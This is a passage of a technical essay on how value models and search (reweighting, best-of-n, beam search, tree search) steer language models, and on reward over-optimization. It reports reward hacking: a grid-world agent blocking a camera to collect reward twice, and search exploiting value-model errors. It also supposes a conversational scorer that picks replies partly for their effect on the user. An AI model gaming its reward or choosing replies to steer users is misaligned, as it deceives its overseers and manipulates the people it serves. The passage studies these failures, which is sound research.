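The method also needs an overseer with good foresight, and a small follow-up shows how much may depend on that. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the original paper's third test, a grid world in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. Ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time. With exact approval, the agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time and never cheated. With a learned model giving the approval, the best run never cheated either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run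 had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have learned too little to do either. Heath also attributes the result to insufficient optimization, which leaves open whether learned approval would stay safe in a competent agent.

### How accurate value models are outside games

In chess, a value model can learn from millions of finished games with undisputed results. Elsewhere, most of the evidence comes from mathematics and other formal reasoning, where one can check a step by logic, and *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on process reward models is still concentrated there. Even within mathematics, accuracy doesn't carry over reliably to harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a benchmark study by Zheng and colleagues, in which existing process reward models typically failed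 on problems harder than those in the two standard datasets and did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step. That study dates from 2024, but *BioPRM* (October 2026), which trains a step checker for laboratory protocols, still cites it as a reason to compare learned checkers with prompted critics.

For agents, researchers mostly measure a scorer indirectly, by how much it improves results. A scorer can rank candidates well while its probabilities are far off, and the gain also depends on how good the candidates are. Mendes and Ritter's best results on WebShop with their trained scorer, about 41%, matched those with GPT-4o in the same role but were well below the 59.6% that human experts achieved. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics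 and coding. It reports typical gains of 10–40% there over generating a single answer, and describes scoring as fragile when the system has to retrieve facts and can only partly verify them. Model size also matters. In *Math-Shepherd*, using a small reward model to choose among a larger model's solutions gave worse results than taking the most common answer.

### Why conversation has no agreed value function

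All of these methods assume that someone can define a good result. This is easy for a chess game or an equation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it is hard to specify a reward that matches what one wants in complex, open-ended settings such as dialogue, and that human ratings don't solve the problem because people tend to favor answers that agree with them. It is also unclear when to score a conversation, since it has no defined end state and advice that pleases someone today may look bad in a month.

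Developers can still train a value function for dialogue by choosing a reward. Liu and colleagues based the reward on human preference data about helpful and harmless replies. Guiding a chatbot with the resulting value network raised its win rate in human comparisons by 5 percentage points. The network predicts one reward model's scores, and preferences from different raters would have produced a different network.

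A score like the 0.75 for the half-finished solution is also harder to interpret in a conversation, because a single policy no longer writes the whole continuation. The user writes half of it, so predicting the outcome means predicting what the user will say. If a value model scores whole conversations, a reply can score highly because of how it is likely to change the user's next message. A system that selects replies by that score is choosing them partly for their effect on the user, even if its developers only meant to reward good answers.

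## How search turns value scores into choices

A value model scores candidate steps, and a rule then turns those scores into a choice. If one step scores 0.7 and another 0.4, a weak rule slightly shifts the language model's probabilities toward the first, while a strict rule picks the first almost every time. The common methods, ordered roughly from least to most strongly favoring high-scoring steps, are reweighting, best-of-n sampling, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search.

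### Reweighting

Reweighting keeps the language model's probabilities but multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the score:

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s) \;\propto\; p(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big).$$

Here $p(a\mid s)$ is the language model's probability for step $a$, $Q(s,a)$ is the value model's score for it, and $\beta$ sets how much the score counts. With $\beta = 0$ the system behaves exactly like the language model alone. As $\beta$ grows, the system becomes more likely to choose the highest-scoring step among those the language model could write.

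Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the exponential formula above exactly maximizes the average score minus a penalty for departing from the language model's probabilities, and that many methods for training language models towards a reward try to solve the same problem. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, the usual measure of departure, which is the average of $\log(\pi/p)$ over the system's choices and is zero when the two policies agree. The penalty is $1/\beta$ per nat, so with $\beta = 5$, moving one nat further from the language model is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by at least 0.2.

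If the language model gives the two steps equal probability, the probability of choosing the better-scored one is $1/(1+e^{-0.3\beta})$. The table shows this probability for several rules, along with MEG, which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices. The goal here is a high score from the value model, and MEG can be at most 0.69 nats with two options.

| Selection rule | Chance of the better-scored step | MEG (nats) |
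|---|---|---|
| Language model alone ($\beta = 0$) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reweighting, $\beta = 5$ | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Reweighting, $\beta = 20$ | 0.998 | 0.68 |

SayCan's product of probability and success estimate is a close relative of this rule, without the exponential and with the top option always winning.

### Best-of-n sampling

Exact reweighting needs a score for every option. That is practical for a robot with a fixed list of skills, but there are far too many possible sentences to score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model instead writes $n$ candidates independently, the value model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. With four candidates in the example, the system ends up with the worse step only if all four are that step, which happens one time in sixteen.

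Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If the two steps scored 0.51 and 0.50, best-of-4 would still choose the first 94% of the time, whereas reweighting with $\beta = 20$ would choose it 55% of the time. Best-of-n can therefore strongly favor one step because of a difference in scores too small to be meaningful.

How far does this move the system from the original language model? Researchers long used the formula

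$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. For $n = 4$ it gives 0.64 nats, but the true divergence in the two-step example is 0.46. With two equally likely options the divergence can never exceed $\log 2 = 0.69$, however many samples one draws, while the formula keeps growing. It is accurate when every possible output is so rare that the same one hardly ever comes up twice, which is typical of long texts.

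In this example the divergence and MEG are equal because the language model had no initial preference between the steps. They generally differ, because KL divergence measures the distance from the language model, while MEG compares the system with random choice. A language model that already picks the better-scored step 99% of the time has a high MEG before any selection, and best-of-n barely changes it.

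The bound also shows that best-of-n needs a lot of computation to apply strong pressure. The bound is 0.64 nats with 4 samples, 1.84 with 16 and 3.17 with 64, so each fourfold increase in samples adds a little over one nat. A variant called rewind-and-repeat keeps drawing candidates until one passes a fixed threshold. Beirami and colleagues found that it wins fewer comparisons against the original model than best-of-n does at the same divergence, but raises the reward more for the same amount of computation.

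### Beam search

Beam search selects among partial solutions rather than waiting for complete answers as best-of-n does. The program starts with a small number $K$ of partial solutions, has the language model extend each one in several ways, scores all the extensions, keeps the best $K$, and repeats.

Selecting at every step can produce a correct solution with much less generated text than selecting among complete solutions. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the language model gets each step right half the time, and the scorer always recognizes a right step. If the model writes four complete solutions, the chance that at least one is correct is 0.4%. If it writes four candidates for each step and the program keeps the best one, the total is still forty steps of text, but the chance of getting all ten steps right is 52%. The selection pressure also adds up across steps. At 0.46 nats per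 step, the system ends up 4.6 nats away from the language model, and by the formula above, best-of-n on complete solutions would need about 270 samples to get that far.

Real scorers are less reliable, and how many samples search saves depends on them. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) says that tree search can need fewer samples than best-of-n when the scores for individual steps are informative. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, recommends beam search for hard questions when only a few samples can be drawn, and best-of-n for simpler tasks when many can.

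A program can also combine selection at each step with voting at the end. *KARL* compares ways of doing this across its parallel searches. Adding up the value model's scores for each distinct answer worked better than counting votes, so the scores carried information beyond how often an answer came up. Taking the run with the highest score worked worse than counting votes. The best version therefore uses both agreement between runs and the value model's score, so it is not a pure maximizer of that score.

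### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search never returns to a partial solution it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search can return to a neglected option and revise its estimate of a step after exploring where that step leads. It does this by running many short simulations, each of which updates a record of how often each option has been visited and how well it has done.

The version by Liu and colleagues builds a new tree for every token it writes. Each simulation has four stages. The first is *selection*. Starting from the current text, the program repeatedly moves to the option that maximizes

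$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

until it reaches a text it has not yet explored. $N(s)$ counts visits to the text so far, $N(s,a)$ counts visits to the option, and $c$ is a constant. The first term favors options that have done well. The second is a bonus for options that the language model considers likely and the program has rarely tried, and it shrinks with every visit.

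In the *expansion* stage, the program adds the language model's most probable next tokens as new branches. In *evaluation*, it uses the value network to score the text so far, or uses the actual reward if the text is complete. In *backup*, it works back towards the root, updating the estimate for each option along the path and adding one to its visit count. The new estimate is any reward on the way plus the average value of what follows, weighted by visits. When the simulations run out, the program chooses a token based on how often it visited each one, usually picking the most visited.

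In the two-step example, let $c = 1$ and let both options start with an estimate of 0.55, the value of the text before them. The first simulation is a tie, so suppose it goes to the better step, which turns out to be worth 0.7. On the second simulation, that step's total is $0.70 + 0.35 = 1.05$ and the untried step's is $0.55 + 0.71 = 1.26$, so the program tries the other step, which turns out to be worth 0.4. The next three simulations go to the better step. By the sixth, the worse step's bonus has grown enough to give it the higher total despite its lower value (1.01 against 0.94), so the program visits it again.

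On this second visit, the program searches one step further. If it finds a continuation worth 0.9, the estimate for the lower-scored step rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and exceeds the other step's 0.7. If the scores stay at 0.7 and 0.4 however far the program searches, about 87 of the first 100 simulations go to the higher-scored step, so choosing the most visited step always selects it.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, the system had to continue a gloomy opening, "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one", on a positive note. The trained policy's most likely next word was "bad", but after a few steps of lookahead, the search ranked "person" higher. Using the same value network to pick the best of 50 samples gave little or no improvement over the policy alone, while tree search gave a 34-point gain.

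### Why selection raises goal-directedness

For a single decision, MEG depends on a system's choices only through their average score. The best predictor in the MEG formula gives each option a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, so the average log-probability it gives the system's choices is $\beta$ times their average score, minus a term that does not depend on those choices. MEG is zero when the average score equals that of random choice, and it grows as the average moves away from that level.

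Reweighting never lowers the average score, because the average rises with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of the scores, which is never negative. Best-of-n never lowers it either, because the best of several draws scores at least as well as any one of them. Adding either method therefore makes the combined system more goal-directed towards the value model's score by construction, so no experiment on the language model is needed to show it. This holds for any score, even one that measures how often a text uses the letter e.

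MEG also counts reliable failure as goal-directed. If the language model writes the worse-scored step 95% of the time, its MEG is already 0.49 before any selection, even though it favors the wrong step. Selection first weakens this preference, so MEG falls until the system is indifferent, at $\beta \approx 9.8$, and then rises. Best-of-n needs 14 samples to choose the better step more often than not. With MacDermott and colleagues' optional minus sign for performance below chance, the measure never falls as selection strengthens.

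Tree search usually has the same effect, but without this guarantee. It follows revised estimates, so it may choose a step with a low initial score because of what comes later. That choice looks like working against the goal if it is measured by the initial scores, so the sensible utility function for such a system is the score of the finished text.

The added goal also lasts only as long as the search. Wei and colleagues contrast rewards in search, which guide the attempt at one problem without changing the model's parameters, with rewards in reinforcement learning, which change the parameters permanently.

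### The language model still decides what is on offer

Suppose there is a third possible step with a score of 0.95, but the language model gives it zero probability. Neither reweighting nor drawing more samples can produce that step, so with $\beta = 20$ the system still chooses the 0.7 step 99.8% of the time. How goal-directed this behavior is depends on which steps we count as options. MEG is 0.68 nats for the two steps the model can write, which is close to the maximum for two options. It drops to about 0.003 nats when we include the third, because a system that pursued high scores would have taken that step.

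Steps that are merely rare cause a milder version of the problem. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five possible outputs, the best of which has a probability of one in 10,000. The system's divergence from the language model levels off early and starts to climb again only at around 10,000 samples, when the best output begins to appear. Tree search uses the language model's probability twice, in the bonus for exploring an option and in deciding which branches to add.

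Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, kept the value model the same but varied how many different next steps the language model could propose at each point. They tested this on Game24, a puzzle that requires combining four given numbers to make 24. Raising the limit from 6 to 20 to 50 increased the success rate of one form of tree search from 43.8% to 71.3% to 80.7%.

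They also tried different models for proposing and scoring steps. The system solved 64.8% of the puzzles when a small fine-tuned model (LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters) proposed steps and a learned value model scored them. It solved only 19.1% when GPT-3.5 proposed steps for the same value model, although GPT-3.5 was generally the stronger model. Part of the drop may have occurred because the value model had learned from the small model's attempts. Replacing the learned value model with a prompted GPT-3.5 lowered the result almost as much, to 21.0%. Changing the proposer had made hardly any difference on Mendes and Ritter's shopping task, so the part that limits a system varies by task.

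### Chess

External search has worked best in games. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters on text about board games. Given a chess position and a move, it writes out the new position, the legal moves, and an estimated chance of winning for each. It reached an estimated Elo rating of 2923 without search, by playing the move with the highest estimate.

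They then put the model inside a Monte Carlo tree search, where it supplied not only the scores but also the rules of the game. With 100 simulations per move the rating was 2988, with 500 it was 3131, and with 2,000 it was 3209. Each doubling of the number of simulations from 100 onwards therefore added about 50 points on average. Under the usual Elo formula, the largest search has an expected score of 84% against the model without search. The ratings are approximate, because Schultz and colleagues estimated them from games against versions of the chess engine Stockfish, and the searching versions would be too slow for the fast games on which the scale rests. Search also helped in Connect Four and Hex. (They trained another version to search without an outside program.)

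Search is easier in chess than in text for several reasons. A position has a few dozen legal moves, and the program can list them all. Schultz and colleagues reserved a share of the starting probability for every legal move, so the search could reach any good move, whereas a search through text can't choose a sentence the model never generates. Each move leads to exactly one new position, and even on random boards unlike anything in real games, the model predicted the next position and the legal moves correctly more than 99% of the time. The program can also examine a terrible move without playing it, and the rules clearly determine who won.

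Clear results matter for training too. The model learned from scores that Stockfish gave to a huge number of positions. Schultz and colleagues list the need for such engines and for large amounts of game data among the limits of their method. They leave open how to design a good value function for general conversation.

### Mathematics and logic

Outside games, how well search does depends heavily on what it is compared with. Feng and colleagues tested several tree searches with a learned value model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A single answer from the language model was correct 41.4% of the time. The best search reached 52.5% but generated about five times as much text.

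For a fairer test, they let the language model write several independent solutions with about the same total length. Taking the most common answer gave 46.8%. Weighting each vote by an outcome reward model's score gave 52.3%, which almost closes the gap. On these problems, about half of the 11-point gain came from having more attempts, most of the rest came from having a scorer, and almost none came from the tree itself.

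Search still did better on tasks where an early choice limits later options. When the methods generated similar amounts of text, the best tree search beat weighted voting by 71.3% to 50.6% on Game24, and by 99.6% to 83.2% on a test of step-by-step logical deduction. In chess endgames, which can last 50 moves, it won 98.8% of games, compared with 73.8% for choosing the best of several sampled attempts.

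The choice of search method also mattered. In one task, the system wrote replies token by token, up to 64 tokens deep, aiming for a high score from a reward model. The language model alone averaged a reward of 0.32. A search that always took the token with the highest immediate value averaged −1.30, while Monte Carlo tree search with the same value model averaged 2.22. Feng and colleagues attribute such gains on deep problems to backup, which uses later estimates to correct earlier ones.

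### Acting on the web

An agent that uses websites can't look ahead as freely as a chess program. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built a search for agents that click, type and scroll through realistic copies of shopping, forum and other sites. Their program keeps a queue of pages it could continue from. It takes the most promising one and shows screenshots to GPT-4o, which rates the task as complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0). The score is the average of 20 ratings. The agent then carries out up to five different actions from that page, adds the resulting pages to the queue, and repeats. After 20 pages, or sooner if a score is high enough, the program goes to the best page it has found.

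This search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of 910 tasks that often require understanding images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, a related benchmark. Those results come from 2024 models, and even then other methods improved performance more. Koh and colleagues list an agent without their search that scored 45.7% on WebArena, thanks to methods designed specifically for web tasks.

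Their tests on 200 VisualWebArena tasks are more informative about search itself. The agent succeeded on 24.5% without search, 32.0% when it could explore 5 pages at each step, and 37.0% with 20 pages. When the agent instead ran several times and the same scorer chose the best complete attempt, the success rate levelled off at about 30%. When Koh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's judgments with the benchmark's own test for success, the rate rose only to 43.5%. That test gives no credit for partial progress, so it is not an ideal guide. Still, the agent failed most tasks even with a scorer that never mistook failure for success, which suggests that the actions it proposed and the shallow search also limited its success.

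The agent can only find out what an action does by doing it, so to try another branch, it has to undo what it did. The browser's "back" button can lose text that the agent has typed or its place on the page, so Koh and colleagues reset the whole site and replayed the actions leading to the page they wanted. This works on a simulated site but not on a real shop, where nobody can reset the company's database.

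*WebOperator* (2025) describes a less disruptive method, in which the agent first tries returning to an earlier page in a second browser tab, so that the main tab is unaffected if something goes wrong. Neither approach can reverse a destructive action such as placing an order. More search therefore takes more computing time and also risks more side effects, because a web agent may send messages or buy things while exploring its options, whereas a chess program can examine bad moves without changing the board. Koh and colleagues suggest a classifier that detects destructive actions and stops the search from trying them.

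### Using value estimates without a tree

Value estimates can also guide a language model without a search program choosing among candidates. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) trained a small network to predict the probability of reaching a possible future outcome, given the situation and a proposed strategy. Such a model is called *goal-conditioned* because the outcome, or goal, is part of its input.

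When the agent proposes a strategy, a language model generates two good outcomes and two bad ones. The network assigns each a probability, and the agent may revise its plan once in response. In one test, GPT-4 tried to persuade a simulated donor, played by GPT-3.5, to give up to \$2 to a children's charity. When the donor called donations a waste of money, the agent at first planned to describe the charity's achievements. The network estimated a 58% chance that the donor would remain unconvinced and an 11% chance that the donor would want to hear more. The agent then switched to offering financial reports and outside endorsements.

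Donations averaged \$0.87 with the agent and \$0.78 with the best tree search, which ran 30 simulations per decision. In Avalon, a hidden-role game, the agent won 47% of games and the best search method won 42%. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, the agent and a tree search both succeeded 48% of the time, but the agent took 5 seconds per decision and the tree search took 46. With only 5 simulations, the search methods did much worse than the agent on all three tasks. These comparisons are loose because each figure comes from 100 runs and some of the methods used different language models. For example, the tree search on WebShop used the much smaller Mixtral-7B.

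Hong and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. When the network gave a single probability of success instead of separate outcomes, the WebShop success rate dropped to 27%, the same as for an agent with no value model. When the agent chose the best of five plans instead of revising one, the rate was 30%. The improvement seems to have come from the information about what might go wrong.

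In this design, the scores don't necessarily determine the agent's choices. The network estimates how likely each outcome is but doesn't rate outcomes as good or bad. The language model determines which outcomes count as good, and it need not act on the probabilities. Establishing whether such an agent is more goal-directed than the language model alone requires observing its behavior.

### When more search makes results worse

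*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) found that the kind of search Feng and colleagues had used could become less accurate with a larger budget. On GSM8K, accuracy was 56.0% with a small budget, 56.7% with a medium one, and 53.6% with a large one of up to 18,000 tokens per problem. The large search was no better than best-of-32, which used about 3,500 tokens. On Game24, accuracy rose from 74.4% to 84.3%, then fell to 82.9%. That drop is about as large as the variation between settings, so the evidence that a larger search can do worse comes mainly from GSM8K.

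In the trees behind wrong answers, the search had used most of its simulations on a few options and neglected the rest. Because the final choice favors the option with the most visits, an early lead could reinforce itself. Running more simulations made the imbalance worse.

The repair changes how the search divides its simulations among candidate steps at the root of the tree. The new rule, *Sequential Halving*, drops the weaker half of the candidates after each round and gives the rest more simulations each. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, each candidate first gets one simulation, the remaining four then get two each, and the last two get four each. To draw a varied set of candidates without repeats, the program adds random numbers called Gumbel noise to their log-probabilities.

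With these changes, accuracy rose steadily with the search budget, to 58.4% on GSM8K and 85.3% on Game24. In a separate test, removing Sequential Halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7. The language model and the value model hadn't changed, so the fault lay in the search algorithm. Liu and colleagues had found a similar fault earlier. Their value network could produce scores in the tens, so when untried options started at zero, the exploration bonus was too small to close the gap, and the search kept to the first path it had tried. They fixed this by starting each option at the value of the text before it.

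More computation therefore doesn't necessarily make a system more goal-directed, in the sense of making it favour high-scoring options more strongly. If a search selects an option because it has visited it often, the choice depends partly on which options it explored earlier.

### Letting the model steer the search

All of these search algorithms follow a fixed rule for where to look next. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model decide instead. A program saves the agent's progress at various points, along with a short summary of each that the model writes. The model then reads all the summaries, picks a point to resume from, and writes an instruction for what to do there. The program restores the work as it stood at that point, including the files in a programming task, so the model doesn't have to undo later changes itself. No value model scores the saved points.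 The language model learns to choose among them by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on whether the final result is correct.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the trained system resolved 54.9% of tasks, compared with 45.2% for the better of two versions of a rival agent that splits its work into separate branches. On BrowseComp-Plus, which KARL also used, a small model trained this way answered 48.8% of questions correctly, compared with 41.5% for an agent that kept its whole history in one long text. Neither rival used tree search with a value model, so the results do not show that the model's own judgment works better than a value model's score.

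This arrangement makes the search's objective harder to identify. In best-of-n or reweighting, the objective is whatever the value model measures, so one can find it by reading the program. In Li and colleagues' system, the program only saves and restores. If a consistent objective guides the search, it is somewhere in the trained language model and can't be identified from the search code.

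## When search exploits the value model's errors

All of these search methods treat the value model's scores as accurate. But the scores contain errors, and when there are many candidates, the highest score is usually an overestimate.

Suppose a language model writes ten candidate steps, each of which would lead to success half the time, and the value model's scores are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores correctly average 0.5, but the highest of the ten averages 0.65. With a hundred candidates, the highest averages 0.75. In both cases, the chosen step still succeeds only half the time. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

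If the steps differ in quality, part of the improvement is real. Say that their true success rates also vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that both the success rates and the errors follow a normal distribution. The top-scored of ten steps then has an average score of 0.72 and a true success rate of 0.61. With a hundred candidates, the numbers are 0.85 and 0.68. Half of the apparent improvement is real because half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences between steps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If $X$ is the true value, $Z$ is an independent error that averages zero, and the score is $\hat X = X + Z$, then

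$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat X - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

In this example, more search makes the overestimate bigger, but it also finds better steps. More generally, if a step's error is independent of its quality, choosing the highest score is on average at least as good as choosing at random. Search can do worse than the language model alone only if the value model's errors raise the scores of bad steps more than those of good steps, or vary more for bad steps.

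A value model could avoid even the overestimate by moving each score toward the average to allow for its uncertainty, giving 0.61 instead of 0.72. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses an idealized scorer of this kind, whose score is the expected true reward given its training data. On average, the answers a system selects with this scorer have a true reward equal to their score.

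### When the value model ranks two steps wrongly

Suppose the two steps that the value model scored 0.7 and 0.4 have true success rates of 0.3 and 0.5. The language model still proposes them equally often.

| Selection rule | Chance of the higher-scored step | Average score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Reweighting, $\beta = 5$ | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
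| Best-of-4 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Reweighting, $\beta = 20$ | 0.998 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

When the value model scores the worse step higher, stronger selection makes the system choose that step more reliably, while its scores make it appear to improve. Tree search would make the same choice unless the value model scored later positions more accurately and the search went far enough ahead to correct the first estimate.

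MEG for a high score rises from 0 to 0.68 nats down the table, just as it did when the scores were right, because it depends on the scores and not on what happens afterwards. The system is therefore coherent, but it pursues a high score instead of true success. MEG for true success also reaches 0.68, with a negative $\beta$, so an observer couldn't tell from this one decision whether the system was pursuing a high score or avoiding success.

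More decisions would settle it. Suppose the value model ranks nine out of ten such pairs correctly, and the system takes the higher-scored step 99.8% of the time. MEG per decision stays at 0.68 for the score but is only about 0.36 for success, assuming the steps in each pair differ equally in success rate, so the score better describes the system's goal. The wrongly ranked pairs are the evidence for this, much as a blue door would show whether a maze-solving network had learned to look for doors or for red things.

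The cause of a wrong ranking also matters. If the value model gives a somewhat different score each time it runs, averaging several runs will often correct the order. But averaging won't help if the model always overrates a certain type of step, and the system will make the same mistake every time.

### How true performance rises and then falls

Researchers call the general problem over-optimization or reward hacking. To measure it, one needs to know how good the selected answers really are, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by the proxy's score, using best-of-n sampling, or trained a policy on it with reinforcement learning.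 In both cases the gold score first rose and later fell, although the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL is the divergence from the original language model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in reweighting). The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and all of the gain is gone at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000, where it still predicted the scores well. Larger proxies and more training data made the decline less severe.

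Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce this decline, as the rule above shows. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

The same curve can come from very simple arithmetic. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its position in the value model's ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The average quality of the answer that best-of-n selects is then

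$$\frac{n}{n+1}\times 0.95^{\,n+1}.$$

This is 0.45 for a single answer, 0.62 for the best of 4, 0.52 for the best of 10 and 0.07 for the best of 50. With a few samples, the system mostly avoids bad answers, but with many it almost always finds an overrated one.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n, true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. Their theorem allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. The wrongly ranked pair in the table is a case of immediate decline. Khalaf and colleagues nevertheless describe the rise and fall as inevitable.

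### Hedging

Because there is at most one turning point, Khalaf and colleagues can look for the best place to stop. Their method, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, and calculates the selection strength at which selecting slightly harder would no longer help. They apply it to best-of-n and to a softer version that draws $n$ candidates and reweights them by score, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reweighting. A very high $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-n. At the turning point, the covariance between score and true reward among the system's choices is zero, so a higher score no longer goes with a better answer. For the wrongly ranked pair, the covariance is negative from the start, and the best setting is $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the scores.

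In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5% of them. With about 50 or more samples, the best $\lambda$ gave roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on preference labels, and in some runs they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Where over-optimization occurred, a tuned $\lambda$ reached the peak reward and avoided the later decline.

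Hedging needs a sample of trustworthy judgments, perhaps from a model that takes too much compute to run on every answer. It also leaves the value model's ranking unchanged. It aims to make the system more successful by making it less goal-directed toward the score, in the MEG sense.

### What a better value model buys

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The team trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used it to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest true reward it reached.

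This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The returns diminish quickly, since a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

Their theory gives an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

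$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original policy, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When $K$ is small, selection is too weak to use everything the value model has learned. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, the data limit the gain. Stronger selection then adds no benefit and risks exploiting errors, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$.

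### Errors at every step

A search that selects among partial solutions can make these mistakes many times in one attempt. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran beam search on competition mathematics with a process reward model. Larger search budgets helped on harder questions but lowered accuracy on easy ones, probably because the language model already got most easy questions right, so more search could fix few errors and had more chances to pick an overrated step. They had first tried a reward model trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues' project, but even best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspect this was because GPT-4 had written the labeled solutions, while their own system used PaLM 2.

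*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, likewise found that wider beams gave flat or falling accuracy across several reasoning models. Search can fail even when good candidates are available. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) traced failures of larger searches to selection steps that discarded every workable path. Researchers identified these paths by sampling several continuations of each candidate and checking whether any reached the right answer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) reports that tree search did no better than best-of-n on 23 problems, despite using more compute. The process reward model's scores were poor estimates of eventual success and became less reliable as the reasoning got longer.

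Small risks add up quickly over a long solution. If each selection has a 5% chance of discarding every workable path, the chance of doing so at some point in 20 steps is 64%. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyzes this process mathematically and shows that generating more candidates makes a workable step more likely to appear, but also gives more unworkable steps a chance to get a high score by luck. The problem is worst for a weak language model, because few of its candidates are workable.

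Their remedy, *maximin* search, chooses which partial solutions to keep as a group. It assumes that similar solutions have similar scoring errors, and maximizes the group's total quality in the worst case allowed by this assumption:

$$\text{sum of scores} \;-\; B\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}}.$$

The sum under the root runs over all pairs in the group, including each solution paired with itself. $K_{ij}$ measures similarity from 0 to 1, and $B$ reflects how large the scoring errors could be. Suppose $B = 0.2$ and the search can keep two solutions. Two nearly identical solutions that both score 0.70 have a total of $1.40 - 0.40 = 1.00$. Two solutions that have nothing in common and score 0.70 and 0.62 have a total of $1.32 - 0.28 = 1.04$, so the search keeps the varied pair. If the value model has overrated the first approach, the second is still available.

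With the same language models and the same process reward model, maximin search was 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points more accurate than ordinary step-by-step beam search on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Joo and Klabjan also report average relative gains of 17–35% across all their benchmarks, but two of the four contain only 30 problems each, so a few extra correct answers can produce a large relative gain. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores on 100 problems, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. The method helps when the value model's errors differ between approaches, but it can't help much when the model overrates every wrong approach.

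### Training on the scores

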